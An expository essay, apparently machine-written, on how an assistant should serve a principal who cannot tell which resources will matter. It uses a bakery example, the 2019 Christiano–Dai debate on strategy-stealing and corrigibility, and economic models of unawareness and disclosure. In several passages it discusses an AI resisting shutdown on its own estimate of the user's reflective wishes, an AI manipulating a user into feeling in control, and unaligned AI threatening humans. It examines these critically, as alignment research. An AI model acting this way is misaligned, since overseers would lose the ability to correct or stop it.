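# How an assistant should act when the person it serves cannot tell which resources will matter

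## The problem and five ways to respond to it

A person who hands planning to an assistant normally still decides what the plans are for. This becomes a problem when the assistant sees that something will be valuable later and the person does not. Suppose the founder of a small bakery tells her assistant to save cash and spend only on a second oven. The assistant learns from the city's notices that the council is about to cap the number of alcohol licences. A licence is cheap today, holders can't resell it, and in a year there will probably be none left. If the bakery ever opens in the evenings, the founder will want one badly, though she has never mentioned it.

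The founder is the principal, the person on whose behalf the assistant makes and carries out plans. AI developers borrowed the word from economics. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses it for those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The assistant may be a human or an AI. A resource here is anything that helps with later goals, such as money, a position, a technology that takes years to develop, a reputation or a piece of information. Its instrumental value is its worth as a means to something else, rather than for its own sake. An alcohol licence, for example, has instrumental value because it allows its holder to sell alcohol.

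Instrumental value depends on how the world will go, which the assistant may well know more about, and on what the principal wants, which is for her to decide. So when they disagree about the licence, they may be disagreeing about what the council will do or about what the founder wants from her life, and the assistant often cannot tell which. In 2019, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who both write about AI safety, debated a version with far higher stakes, in which people rely on AI systems that serve them while competing against AI systems that do not.

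### Three kinds of ignorance

The founder may be overlooking the licence for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

She may only be missing a fact. She knows what an alcohol licence is and has wondered about opening in the evening, but she has not heard about the cap. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes uncertainty as being able to conceive of an event without knowing whether it is the case. This is the easy case because the assistant can tell her about the cap in one sentence, and even a question that happens to mention it would be enough.

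Or she may not know her own values. She has read the notice and still cannot say whether she would like running a place that stays open until midnight. People often learn what they like by trying things, which makes it harder for an assistant to learn their preferences by watching them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who picks repeatedly among several options and learns from each payoff, while a robot helps but sees only the picks. The paper shows that a person who does better alone does not necessarily do better with the robot's help, and that someone whose picks reveal more about the payoffs can do better with it.

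*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can recover about such a learner's preferences, assuming only that the learner's average shortfall against the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who always guesses that the learner's last choice is the best one will do almost as well as the learner. But no method can guarantee recovering how much the learner values each option, because for every method there is some learner on whom its total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. In the bakery example, the assistant needs the sizes of the two values to judge whether a licence is worth giving up an oven for, and watching what the founder settles on may reveal only their order. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the sizes become recoverable if the learner chooses each option with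 a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated value, and those estimates converge on the truth, but an assistant has no guarantee that its principal behaves this way.

The remaining possibility is that the founder has never conceived of a bakery serving alcohol. Economists call this unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In his example, a firm is for sale at $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, but the buyer has not conceived of any lawsuit. In Holliday's model, a person who is aware of an event is also aware of its absence, so a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is also unaware of the possibility that there will be none. This is different from giving the lawsuit a probability of zero.

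Schipper points out that people may know in general that some things escape them, but they cannot know that they are unaware of a specific event. The founder therefore cannot put the licence on her list of things to ask about. Even a little awareness may not be enough. In an example from *Partial Awareness* (2018), a buyer knows that quantum computers have some desirable property but has no concept of the property itself, and so cannot directly demand a machine that has it.

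The other consequence is that a principal's confident answer is poor evidence that she has considered the matter. Holliday describes an investor who is sure that a company is profitable when it is actually committing fraud. The investor understands the concept of profit, and may be so sure because he has never thought of that sort of fraud. Once he hears of it, he might see that none of his checks ruled it out.

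### Five responses

The assistant can defer, acting on the principal's judgement where it differs from its own, and buy the oven. Deferring follows elicited preferences, meaning what the principal says or shows she wants now, though what she says and what she shows can differ. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which about three-quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well through their choices as through their statements. When deciding between an agent that used their choices and one that used their statements, most subjects (82%) delegated to the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. An assistant can also voice disagreement and still defer. Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns about a way of fixing a software bug and then attempt the fix the user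 asked for.

The assistant can act on its own estimate of the founder's preferences on reflection, meaning what she would want after learning the facts and thinking them through. It buys the licence because it thinks she would be glad of it, but it may guess wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The bakery's assistant would be overriding an instruction rather than misreading one, which seems harder to excuse. OpenAI's remedy, which applies to both cases, is to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask where appropriate, and take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse.

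The assistant can ask. A bare question ("oven or licence?") takes little effort to answer, but Askell and colleagues list needless clarifying questions on simple tasks among the faults that make a model annoying. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) concerns assistants that weigh what an answer is worth before asking, a calculation shown later in the household robot's case. Even a useful question is limited, because the answer can contain only what the person already has in mind. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions from language models, concluded that such questions do not ensure a perfect recommendation and that the remaining assumptions should stay open to examination.

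The assistant can explain and then ask. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the best evidence that this differs from asking alone. They sort the features of a product by what a person needs before forming a preference. For some features, such as price, people need only be asked. For others they need to see examples, and for the rest they need domain knowledge that someone has to supply. The study had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each about ten features. Nobody could answer on all ten straight away. When participants requested an explanation, they went on to state a preference 75% of the time. After seeing examples, they did so 85% of the time.

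Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models, since overtaken by newer ones, as shopping assistants for simulated customers of this kind. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the customer's full preferences from the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had five turns of conversation with a customer who began with only a few preferences, the pair ended with the right item 27.6% of the time, and no model passed 56% in any product category. The models could search well enough, but they taught the customers too little, and some customers failed to recognise the right item when they saw it. The simulation also made the task easier for the models, since one suitable explanation always sufficed and the customers never forgot or changed their minds.

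Explaining works only if the assistant wants to explain. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) analyses a principal who offers contracts without knowing the other side's costs. If she has overlooked only the possibility that those costs are lower than she imagines, the other side has no reason to tell her. Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2023), discussed in a later section, studies a broker in a similar position.

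Finally, the assistant can keep options open by buying neither, holding the cash, and waiting to see whether the founder starts talking about evenings. This respects her judgement and avoids a wrong guess. But the council will not hold a licence for her, and once the licences have gone, she can no longer choose to buy one.

### One purchase, five results

An invented example lets us compare the drawbacks of the responses numerically. Resource A, the oven, is worth 10. Resource B, the licence, is worth 30 if the bakery opens in the evenings and 0 if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The founder ignores B, and she can afford only one of the two resources. The table gives the average result of each response, both at these odds and if the assistant's estimate is wrong and the true chance that the bakery opens in the evenings is one in five. In the table, q is the chance that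 B is gone before anyone knows its worth.

| Response | B pays with chance 1/2 | B pays with chance 1/5 | What the result depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 10 | 10 | The worth of A |
| Ask | 9 | 9 | Whether the principal has thought about B |
| Act on an estimate | 15 | 6 | The chance that B pays |
| Explain, then ask | 16 | 10.6 | How well she judges B afterwards |
| Wait | 20 − 10q | 14 − 4q | The chance that B disappears |

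Deferring yields 10 whatever happens to B, but it misses the gain when B turns out to be worth more. Asking the bare question takes 1 off the payoff and returns "A", which the assistant already knew, so it leaves 9. The question fails to help only because of the founder's unawareness. If she had already known about the licence and whether she would open in the evenings, her answer would have identified the better resource every time, for an average payoff of 20, or 19 after subtracting the 1 for asking.

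If the assistant buys B because it estimates a one-in-two chance that B will yield 30, it expects to gain 15. Buying B beats deferring to the founder only if that chance is above one in three. If the true chance is one in five, the assistant gains 4 less on average than it would have by doing as the founder said.

Explaining also takes 1 off the result, and the example assumes that it lets the founder judge B correctly 80% of the time. When B is worth 30, she then averages 26, because she buys B four times in five and A otherwise. When B is worthless, she averages 8. The mean is 17, or 16 after subtracting the 1. She can do better than an assistant that knows more because the explanation combines what the assistant knows about the cap with what she knows, or can work out, about how she wants to spend her evenings. If her accuracy is below about 73%, explaining does worse than acting on the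 assistant's estimate. The 75% that Saracay and colleagues measured can't be used as her accuracy, because their participants only had to state some preference, and nobody checked whether it was the right one. If the explanation is so one-sided that she always buys B, the result is 14, which is 1 less than the assistant would get by acting on its own estimate.

Waiting yields 30 if B proves valuable and is still there, and 10 in every other case, since A remains for sale. The average is 20 − 10q. Waiting therefore ties with explaining at q = 0.4 and with acting on the estimate at q = 0.5, and does worse than each at higher values of q. It never does worse than deferring, but only because the example assumes that the delay is free and A stays available. If A vanished whenever B did, the average would be 20 − 20q, and waiting would tie with explaining at q = 0.2.

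With these numbers no response is clearly best, and to choose among them an assistant would need to know q, the founder's accuracy and the quality of its own estimate, none of which it is given. Each later case covers one or two of these unknowns. The 2019 dispute contrasts deferring with acting on an estimate. The case of the investor and the broker tests explaining when the one who could explain may gain by keeping quiet, and the household robot case tests asking. The robot whose instructions omit something valuable shows the problem with deferring to the literal wording of a request. A machine that lets a person veto its plan acts on its estimate only as far as that person allows, and the case of an assistant that protects a person's options tests waiting. The Claude agents that traded for 69 people also acted on estimates, and real people could say afterwards how it went.

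## The 2019 dispute over a chess player and an assistant that sees further

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and AI systems with goals of their own control the other 1%. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) asked whether people could expect to have at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. AI safety researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what the people it serves want, and unaligned if it pursues something else. An unaligned system seems to have an advantage because its goal is already settled. If that goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, the system can make every investment to that end, while people have mostly not decided what they want the universe for.

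Christiano hoped that this would matter less than it seems, because a good plan for making paperclips on that scale starts with acquiring money, technology and position, which people can use for other things. His assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a matching strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that was available to an opponent. Christiano expected an aligned AI to find strategies by the same procedure as the unaligned AI, without having to spy on it, and to make the money for humans instead.

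### Why a majority might keep its share

The 99% figure comes from a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, each player picks an action. The actions and an unknown fact about the world determine each player's share of the prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The games are also symmetric, so no player starts with an advantage over another.

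Suppose one of 100 players is an unaligned AI that picks its action by whatever method it likes, and the other 99 each independently use that same method. By symmetry, all 100 have the same expected share. Because the shares add up to 1, the AI's expected share is 1% and the others' combined expected share is 99%, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares. It does this by splitting into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and having each group copy the opposition's method.

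The guarantee rises in steps. A coalition with 65% of the players falls short of two-thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only half the value. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the theorem could not guarantee more, because in some games a coalition just under two-thirds cannot get more than half.

The proof also assumes that the majority can copy the minority's strategy. Taylor noted that the majority would need to know something about that strategy, and that what works in the real world depends on one's situation. The owner of a harbour and the owner of a mine can't get rich by doing the same thing. Taylor therefore suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, but did not find it obvious how anyone could infer this from another agent's behaviour.

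Christiano considered the assumption a good enough approximation to act on while studying the ways it might fail. He listed eleven, beginning with the one he thought most important, that people might not manage to build aligned AI at all. Another is that humans need to stay alive, so an AI that doesn't care about them can threaten them with a plague. Humans also want things besides influence over the distant future. If they spend a tenth of their resources on that influence while an AI with 1% of all resources spends everything, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for a newsletter, accepted that a united 99% with aligned AI would probably keep its share, but was unsure how the world would get into that position.

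### The overlooked resource

Dai thought the list had missed something, and first asked, in the comments on Christiano's post, how an aligned AI could find strategies the way an unaligned AI does. The unaligned AI plans backwards from a final goal, which an assistant serving its user's short-term aims doesn't have. Christiano answered that the assistant would look for a strategy that was good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do at least as well as finding a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals. Asked what "good for the user" meant, he said that the assistant would pursue the kinds of resources the user thinks are valuable, while avoiding downsides the user would consider serious.

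Dai asked what happens if the user fails to realise that a certain kind of resource is valuable. Dai used "resources" broadly, to include strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop. Dai could not see how an assistant that relies on the user to work out which of these to pursue today would keep up with AI systems that plan far better than any human.

Christiano replied that the user does not have to know which resource matters. If she expects that whatever the others are gathering will turn out more useful than what her assistant is gathering, then in her view the assistant does better by gathering the same thing. He thought that as long as she and the assistant both understand this argument, the assistant should do no worse than it would by "stealing" the unaligned AI's strategy.

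For the bakery founder, who can't ask for the licence by name, this would amount to a standing instruction to get her anything that other bakeries are chasing and she has not thought of. That works if other bakeries are visibly buying licences. If every bakery in town has missed the cap, she has no reason to expect that anyone is doing better than she is, so the argument doesn't apply. This problem is less serious in Christiano's scenario, which assumes that the rivals are far-sighted.

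Dai answered with the example of a human playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human can see that the opponent is gathering more useful resources, in the form of better positions on the board, but can't use that knowledge to do the same. The only remedy is for the human to hand over every decision to their own AI, which plays directly to win, and to give up any preferences about how to win.

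Christiano wrote that he would have little time for the discussion in the near future. Whether the example refutes his reply depends on what he meant by the user's "view", which became clear only after Dai restated the objection at more length.

### Preferences before and after reflection

Part of the confusion came from Christiano's earlier writing. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ways an AI might learn what someone wants. An ambitious learner works out what the person wants over the very long term, well enough to carry on if they died tomorrow, and it may pursue very different subgoals from theirs for months or years. A narrow learner picks up the subgoals the person is already pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes the person would recognise, but otherwise it sticks to their plan. Christiano used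 the term "act-based" for agents that work from such short-term preferences. He hoped that these preferences could include acquiring resources and staying in control of one's AI systems, and that an AI could pursue them with all its ingenuity.

Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. When Christiano argued that his assistants would be safe, he seemed to mean preferences about things like the Tuesday appointment. When he argued that they could compete, he also included the preference to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An assistant that learned only the narrower preferences would save for the founder's oven but ignore the licence.

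Christiano answered that he never meant a narrow learner to compete by itself. Narrow learning, such as imitating a person or seeking their approval, produces nothing more capable than the overseer it learns from. It is a training step in a scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. An overseer uses AI helpers to reach better judgements than either could reach alone, developers train a new model to match what they achieve together, and that model becomes the helper in the next round. The AI that people finally deploy has learned from an even smarter AI, whose valuations of resources would reflect everything unaligned AIs know about which ones will be helpful.

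Christiano also said he meant preferences on reflection rather than elicited ones, and gave the example of the wish to remain in control. A user dealing with a very capable AI may have no way to tell whether she is in control. If the assistant aimed only at her present judgement, it could succeed by making her feel in charge while it decided everything. So "keep me in control" only makes sense if it means what she would recognise as control if she understood the situation, and the same goes for "keep me well informed". He thought resources were essentially the same case. The user can't tell which ones will help her reach her long-term goals, but she still wants the AI to accumulate them.

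This is his real answer to Dai, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark about resources the user "thinks are valuable". An assistant that followed the earlier remark would leave the founder without a licence, but one that followed this answer might well buy it.

Issa Rice, another commenter, was still confused and listed six senses in which preferences can be "short" or "long". The table shows them beside Christiano's answer.

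| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the preference looks | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| What the AI evaluates | Its next action | Open-ended progress towards a goal | Short |
| How much the person has reflected | As they are now | After much more thought | Long |
| How deep the AI's search goes | It misses interesting consequences | It finds them | Either, since this is only the AI's skill |
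| How the AI's aim picks out what the person wants | "Whatever she wants" | The particular thing that she wants | Either |
| How a person can check the plan | By understanding the reasons | By a procedure for judging them, with AI help | No part of the definition |

In the bakery, then, the assistant would start by asking what the founder would want it to do this month if she knew about the cap and had thought it through, rather than what would make her life go best.

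Abram Demski objected that a preference for the near future, taken literally, would have the AI feed us sweets, because on reflection we do like the taste and refuse them for the sake of later years. But Christiano meant preferences about what happens soon, ranked partly by its much later consequences. He also said that the distinction between short-term and long-term preferences matters little if the AI estimates preferences on reflection perfectly, and that its main importance is in how the AI can fall short. His 2017 post *Corrigibility* gives a reason to care about these failures. If an AI stays under its overseer's control only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight mismatch in values makes the two adversaries. An AI that has misjudged this month's purchase can still know that the founder wants to be able to cancel it.

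Rice also worried that an assistant that does what a person would want on reflection will often make her unhappy now, since the point of reflecting is to change one's mind. Christiano replied that he cared about a person's "actual preferences", meaning preferences such that she would rather have an AI that satisfies them than any other kind of AI. He thought some idealised process of reflection was the best mechanism anyone could hope for to capture them, but he allowed that any given process might fail, for example by making the person selfish. This target is hard to disagree with, but it is also hard to use. The founder who finds the oven money spent on a licence may be grateful in a year, or she may decide after reflecting that she most minds having an assistant who spends her money without asking. The definition allows for either reaction, so the assistant has to guess which she will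 have.

### The chess game again

Dai's example is decisive if the assistant serves elicited preferences, because a club player who tells an engine which pieces to protect will lose to an engine that nobody is instructing. But the example is much weaker if the assistant serves preferences on reflection. A comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains why, using AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess and other board games. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move that its neural network proposes at first glance, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after searching through many continuations. An assistant that plays the searched move each turn satisfies only preferences about the next move, yet it plays exactly as well as one that plays to win, so it doesn't have to choose,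 as Dai suggested, between serving someone's short-term preferences and playing directly for victory.

So the reply holds as a claim about strength of play, though chess makes it easier to defend. AlphaZero's search works because the rules of the game fix what counts as winning, and nobody disputes them. The founder has no such rule for scoring the situations her bakery might end up in, and deciding what the rule should be would be part of her reflection. A club player also wouldn't find AlphaZero's move by thinking for a week, or probably for a year. People can't get that far by reflection unless machines do much of it. Christiano described "humans with AI help" as a hypothesis about how to capture preferences on reflection, not as part of the definition.

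The player keeps fairly little control. She can resign, switch the engine off or decide what to do with the prize money, but if she overrules a single move she may lose the game. Dai was right that she has to hand over every move, but the example doesn't show that this goes beyond what Christiano was proposing, which was already close to it. Of the five responses open to an assistant, he was defending the one in which it acts on its own estimate of what the principal would want after reflection, even though some of his phrases sounded like deference.

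Steven Byrnes returned to the problem in March 2026, in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*. Byrnes does not think that iterated distillation and amplification would work very well, but wants to keep one idea from it: an AI that evaluates each plan as its supervisor would evaluate it now, so that a plan to brainwash the supervisor into approving scores badly from the start. But suppose the AI is inventing some futuristic technology and has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor has no idea what that means, so a learned copy of the supervisor's judgement cannot rate the plan either. The same problem arises with the founder's judgement of a licence she has never thought about.

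Byrnes sees a human parallel in people who take pride in being honest because someone they admire values honesty. They won't trick that person into thinking them honest, even if they are sure they could get away with it. The admired person doesn't need to understand their work to have this effect. Byrnes doesn't say so, but this suggests to me a partial solution for the assistant. A principal's judgement may be good enough to govern how the assistant treats her, even when she cannot tell which resources will matter. *Corrigibility* made a compatible claim in 2017, that predicting whether someone is being misled is easier than devising the deception.

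In the comments, Dai asked what would correct the AI if the approval it imagined drifted away from what was actually good. Byrnes answered that the post shared something learned while looking for a plan to align AI, not a plan itself.

### Getting into position and asking later

Christiano thought it much better for an assistant to do what its user wants than to estimate her values in full and then pursue them. He said that one natural way of doing what she wants is to get into a good position to influence the world and ask her later.

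He had explained part of the reason a year earlier, in the comments under Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Let V be the AI's estimate of the user's values. If the AI asks which behaviour is best according to V, it has no reason to check V with anyone, because finding out whether V is right has no value according to V. If it asks what it should do given that V is only its best guess, it has a reason to consult the user, since her answer might show that the guess was wrong.

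Dai had assumed that any sensible estimate of someone's values would include uncertainty, and that this would solve the problem. Christiano thought uncertainty was not enough, because the AI also had to represent the fact that V is supposed to be the user's values, or it wouldn't know what would count as evidence about them. He thought it also had to monitor its own planning. If it works backwards from a goal and reaches the step of making sure that "this meddlesome human" can't stop it, it should notice that the step is bad. Even when it is looking for the fastest way to make toast, it should consider the drawbacks of that way at the same time.

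Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant sees a 60% chance that the founder would prefer to keep running a daytime bakery and a 40% chance that she would prefer evenings. If it commits all her money to the likelier plan, and the result is worth 100 when the plan is right and nothing when it is wrong, the average result is 60. If it holds the money and asks her in six months, and the delay reduces the value by a tenth, the result is 90 whichever she chooses. Asking later is better as long as the delay reduces the value by less than 40% and her answer is right.

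The arithmetic assumes that the money will still buy either plan in six months, but the cap on licences may prevent that. How flexible a resource is depends on what will still be available later, which the founder doesn't know. An assistant told to gather flexible influence would probably keep the cash anyway, because cash looks like the most flexible thing the founder could own and a licence looks specialised.

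Dai raised a similar possibility on a larger scale. An unaligned AI might get the resources it needs by using up ones that humans will need. If the aligned AI copies it, those resources may be gone by the time people work out their goals. Dai then withdrew the point because Christiano intended this kind of race only as an interim arrangement, to end within perhaps a thousand years and before anyone has used most of the universe's resources. Losses over that period could be small compared with what remains, whereas the founder has about a year before the licences are gone.

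### Two readings of "corrigible"

Both writers wanted the assistant to be corrigible, but they took some time to discover that they meant different things by it. Christiano uses the term very broadly in *Corrigibility*. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keep him informed, help him clarify his preferences, and help him acquire resources and remain in effective control of them. He expected this disposition to strengthen itself, because even an AI with a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can tell that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate. He compared this to a basin of attraction, where anything that starts close enough ends up in the same place.

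The narrower reading comes from a paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, although rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown and changes to their preferences. Among other things, it must tolerate attempts to turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and must repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it. These requirements apply whenever the creators try to intervene, whatever they would think after a long period of reflection.

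Dai gave an example in which the readings lead to different behavior. An AI that serves its user's preferences on reflection concludes, correctly or not, that on reflection she would want it to keep running, so it resists when she tries to shut it off. Christiano replied that satisfying someone's preferences on reflection is not the same as being corrigible. An AI built the way he proposed would be corrigible if those preferences included a preference for corrigibility, but they might not. He added that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases for robustness, even where they would not choose it on reflection.

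That is a large concession, because if the AI consults only its own estimate of what the user would want, a mistake in the estimate also disables the means of correcting it. To enforce corrigibility, the AI must give some weight to a person's actual attempt to switch it off, even when it estimates that the person would not want that. A later section uses formal results on vetoes and shutdown to examine when this can work.

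Christiano still took comfort in the idea that corrigibility is relatively easy to learn. He argued that an AI that had learned it and departed from it anyway would either be doing something better by the user's considered preferences or be making a predictable mistake, which a smart enough AI might avoid. Dai did not think this followed, because the AI would also have to learn how its user ought to reflect, and to model the right person in the right state of mind. It could correctly understand that she wants an off switch today, but reflect on her behalf in the wrong way and conclude that she doesn't really want one. Christiano agreed that the AI would still need to be trying to do the right thing, and said he most expected failure there.

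Stuart Armstrong had raised the question of which person to model the year before, in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). He imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, asks for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. Armstrong then supposes that the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, but has a seriously flawed picture of what he was like then. The valet could try to leave control with the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was. And if the billionaire asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, the valet will be shaping the values he is supposed to consult. Armstrong concluded that strong corrigibility requires an AI to work out human values, and that once it has done so, corrigibility adds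 little.

In the comments, Dai imagined an honest AI whose moral reasoning is slightly lopsided, and which persuades its user of a mistaken value. If the AI is meant to be corrigible to the user as she was at the start, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back towards what she used to believe. If it is meant to be corrigible to the current user, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it. Christiano agreed with both points and chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence the user's values only in ways she wants, and he ranked the remaining problems well below alignment. An assistant that explains before it asks runs the same risk on a small scale. If it favours evening trade when it tells the founder about the cap, she may come to want evenings because of how it told her.

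### When both sides can lose

Taylor's proof works only if the shares always add up to the same total, which is not true of many contests. For example, Christiano lists a world where 1% of the agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The other 99% could make the same threat, but they have much more to lose by carrying it out.

Dai has since built a small game to show that a cautious side can lose even when it has the same moves as its rival. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, a victory by B at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and has a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. A can press it, pass, or surrender and let B win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning.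 If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

Pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, and passing is worth 1.5, so B will press if given the chance. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins without pressing the button, although A had the first turn and the same options. If A had placed no value on a world run by B, A would have pressed and won six times in ten. A loses because it far prefers B's victory to a disaster, while B is indifferent between A's victory and a disaster.

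A defender of the assumption could argue that such games are rare where it counts, because once people have solved alignment, those who care mainly about the very long run are dividing up a nearly fixed stock of stars. Dai doubts this, partly because rivals may use up resources in the race to claim more. In another of Dai's examples, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by spending what they have. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the spending. At equilibrium, each spends half of its holdings and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have had a whole one. The button game is a stronger counterexample to the assumption, because this one shows waste but gives neither player an advantage.

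A chess player normally wants only to win, so she gives up little by handing her moves to an engine that plays to win. But if A hands its decisions to an assistant that plays to win, the assistant presses the button, and A gets 1.8 when surrender would have given it 2. To serve A properly, the assistant has to know how much A values a world that B runs. If it puts that value at 1.5 instead of 2, it will press the button, and no amount of knowledge about the game will reveal the mistake.

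## An investor who does not know what the broker knows

Christiano hoped to train an assistant that keeps its user informed. Economists often start from a less hopeful case, in which an adviser knows what the client is missing and may earn less by mentioning it. Piermont models this case with an investor choosing among three assets, α, β and γ, with the help of a broker. The exchange rate is equally likely to turn out good or bad. The broker knows this, but the investor has never thought about exchange rates, so he can't write a contract that depends on them.

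| Asset | Investor, if the rate is good | Investor, if the rate is bad | Broker, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| γ | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The broker's payoffs could be commissions, which would explain why they don't depend on the exchange rate. The investor couldn't draw up this table himself. He only needs to know what each asset is worth to him on average, which is 2 for α, 3 for β and 1 for γ. He picks β and gets 3, and the broker gets 2.

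If the broker explains exchange rates to the investor and leaves him free to choose, he will ask for α when the rate is good and β when it is bad. He then averages 5 and she averages 1. Explaining would raise his average by 2 and lower hers by 1, so she keeps quiet. She hasn't lied, and β is the best contract he can describe.

### A promise that makes explaining pay

Both would do better with a contract for γ when the rate is good and β when it is bad, which would give the investor 4 and the broker 3. But the broker can't get this contract by explaining exchange rates to the investor, because once he understands them he will prefer α to γ when the rate is good.

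Piermont's remedy, iterated revelation, has the investor tie his own hands before he learns anything:

1. The investor proposes a contract that he can already describe. It stands unless the broker agrees to replace it.
2. The broker reveals something new or stops. If she stops, the standing contract takes effect.
3. If she reveals something, the investor proposes a contract that may use what he has just learned.
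4. If she accepts, the new contract becomes the standing one and they return to step 2. If she rejects it, the old one takes effect and the process ends.

In the example the standing contract is β, which guarantees the broker 2. After she explains exchange rates, the investor can choose an asset for each rate, which makes nine possible contracts. These four matter most:

| Good rate | Bad rate | Investor | Broker |
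|---|---|---|---|
| β | β | 3 | 2 |
| α | β | 5 | 1 |
| α | γ | 2 | 2 |
| γ | β | 4 | 3 |

The investor would like the second contract, but the broker would reject it and keep her 2. The last contract is the best for him of all those that give her at least 2, so he offers it and she accepts. The improved contract appears as α then γ in the March 2024 text of the paper. This must be a slip, since that contract would leave the investor with less than he gets from β.

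The investor still gets 4, which is 1 less than if he had known about exchange rates from the start. No other arrangement would recover the difference here. Only three contracts are efficient, meaning that neither person could gain from a change without the other losing. They pay the investor and the broker 5 and 1, 4 and 3, or 1 and 4. The broker won't speak for less than 2 and the investor won't take part for less than 3, so only the contract that pays 4 and 3 is acceptable to both.

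### Explaining a little at a time

Suppose the investor hasn't heard of β either. Left alone, he picks α, which gives him 2 and the broker nothing. If she tells him everything at once, he asks for α and β as before, and he gets 5 and she gets 1. Both gain, so she has a reason to tell him even without a promise.

But she can do better by telling him about β and not about exchange rates. He then switches to β whatever the rate, which gives them 3 and 2. If she could speak only once, she would stop there. With a second round, β becomes the standing contract and they are back in the first example. She explains exchange rates, he offers γ and β, and they finish with 4 and 3.

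With extra rounds, the broker ends up revealing everything she knows, but she raises her guaranteed minimum before she reveals the rest, which leaves the investor with 4 instead of 5. This example suggests that an adviser who brings up options one at a time may be doing it to secure more for herself rather than to spare the client's attention.

Piermont proves that iterated revelation can achieve any outcome that voluntary disclosure can achieve. The only condition on the outcome is that an expert who can describe more contracts never ends up worse off than one who can describe fewer, since otherwise she would pretend to know less. When an outcome meets this condition, some version of the procedure produces it and makes full disclosure at least as good for the expert as any alternative. A broker who would earn exactly the same by keeping something back might still do so.

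The theorem also implies that an investor who can't make a credible promise can't guarantee full disclosure by any other means. Piermont doubts, for instance, that a politician writing successive drafts of a law could credibly promise a scientific adviser a veto over each one.

The investor must also decide what to propose at each step, and he could bluff. In the first example, he could commit himself to α, which pays the broker nothing. If she then explains exchange rates, she will accept the contract for α and β because it gives her 1 instead of 0, and he gets the full 5. If she has nothing to explain, he gets 2 instead of the 3 he could have had with an honest opening. Let p be the chance that she has something to tell him. The bluff is worth 2 + 3p on average and the honest opening is worth 3 + p, so the bluff is better if p is above one half.

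The investor has no good basis for estimating p, since it concerns things he has never conceived of. Piermont therefore considers a cautious investor, who wants the best result he can be sure of whatever the broker knows. At each step, this investor should propose the contract that is best for him now, among those the broker will accept, as if she had nothing further to reveal. He starts by proposing β.

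All this assumes that the broker can hide things but can't invent them, and that new information never changes the value of the old contracts. The second assumption fits exchange rates better than a bakery. A founder who hears about the licence cap may consider a supper trade and decide that the oven she had chosen is the wrong one.

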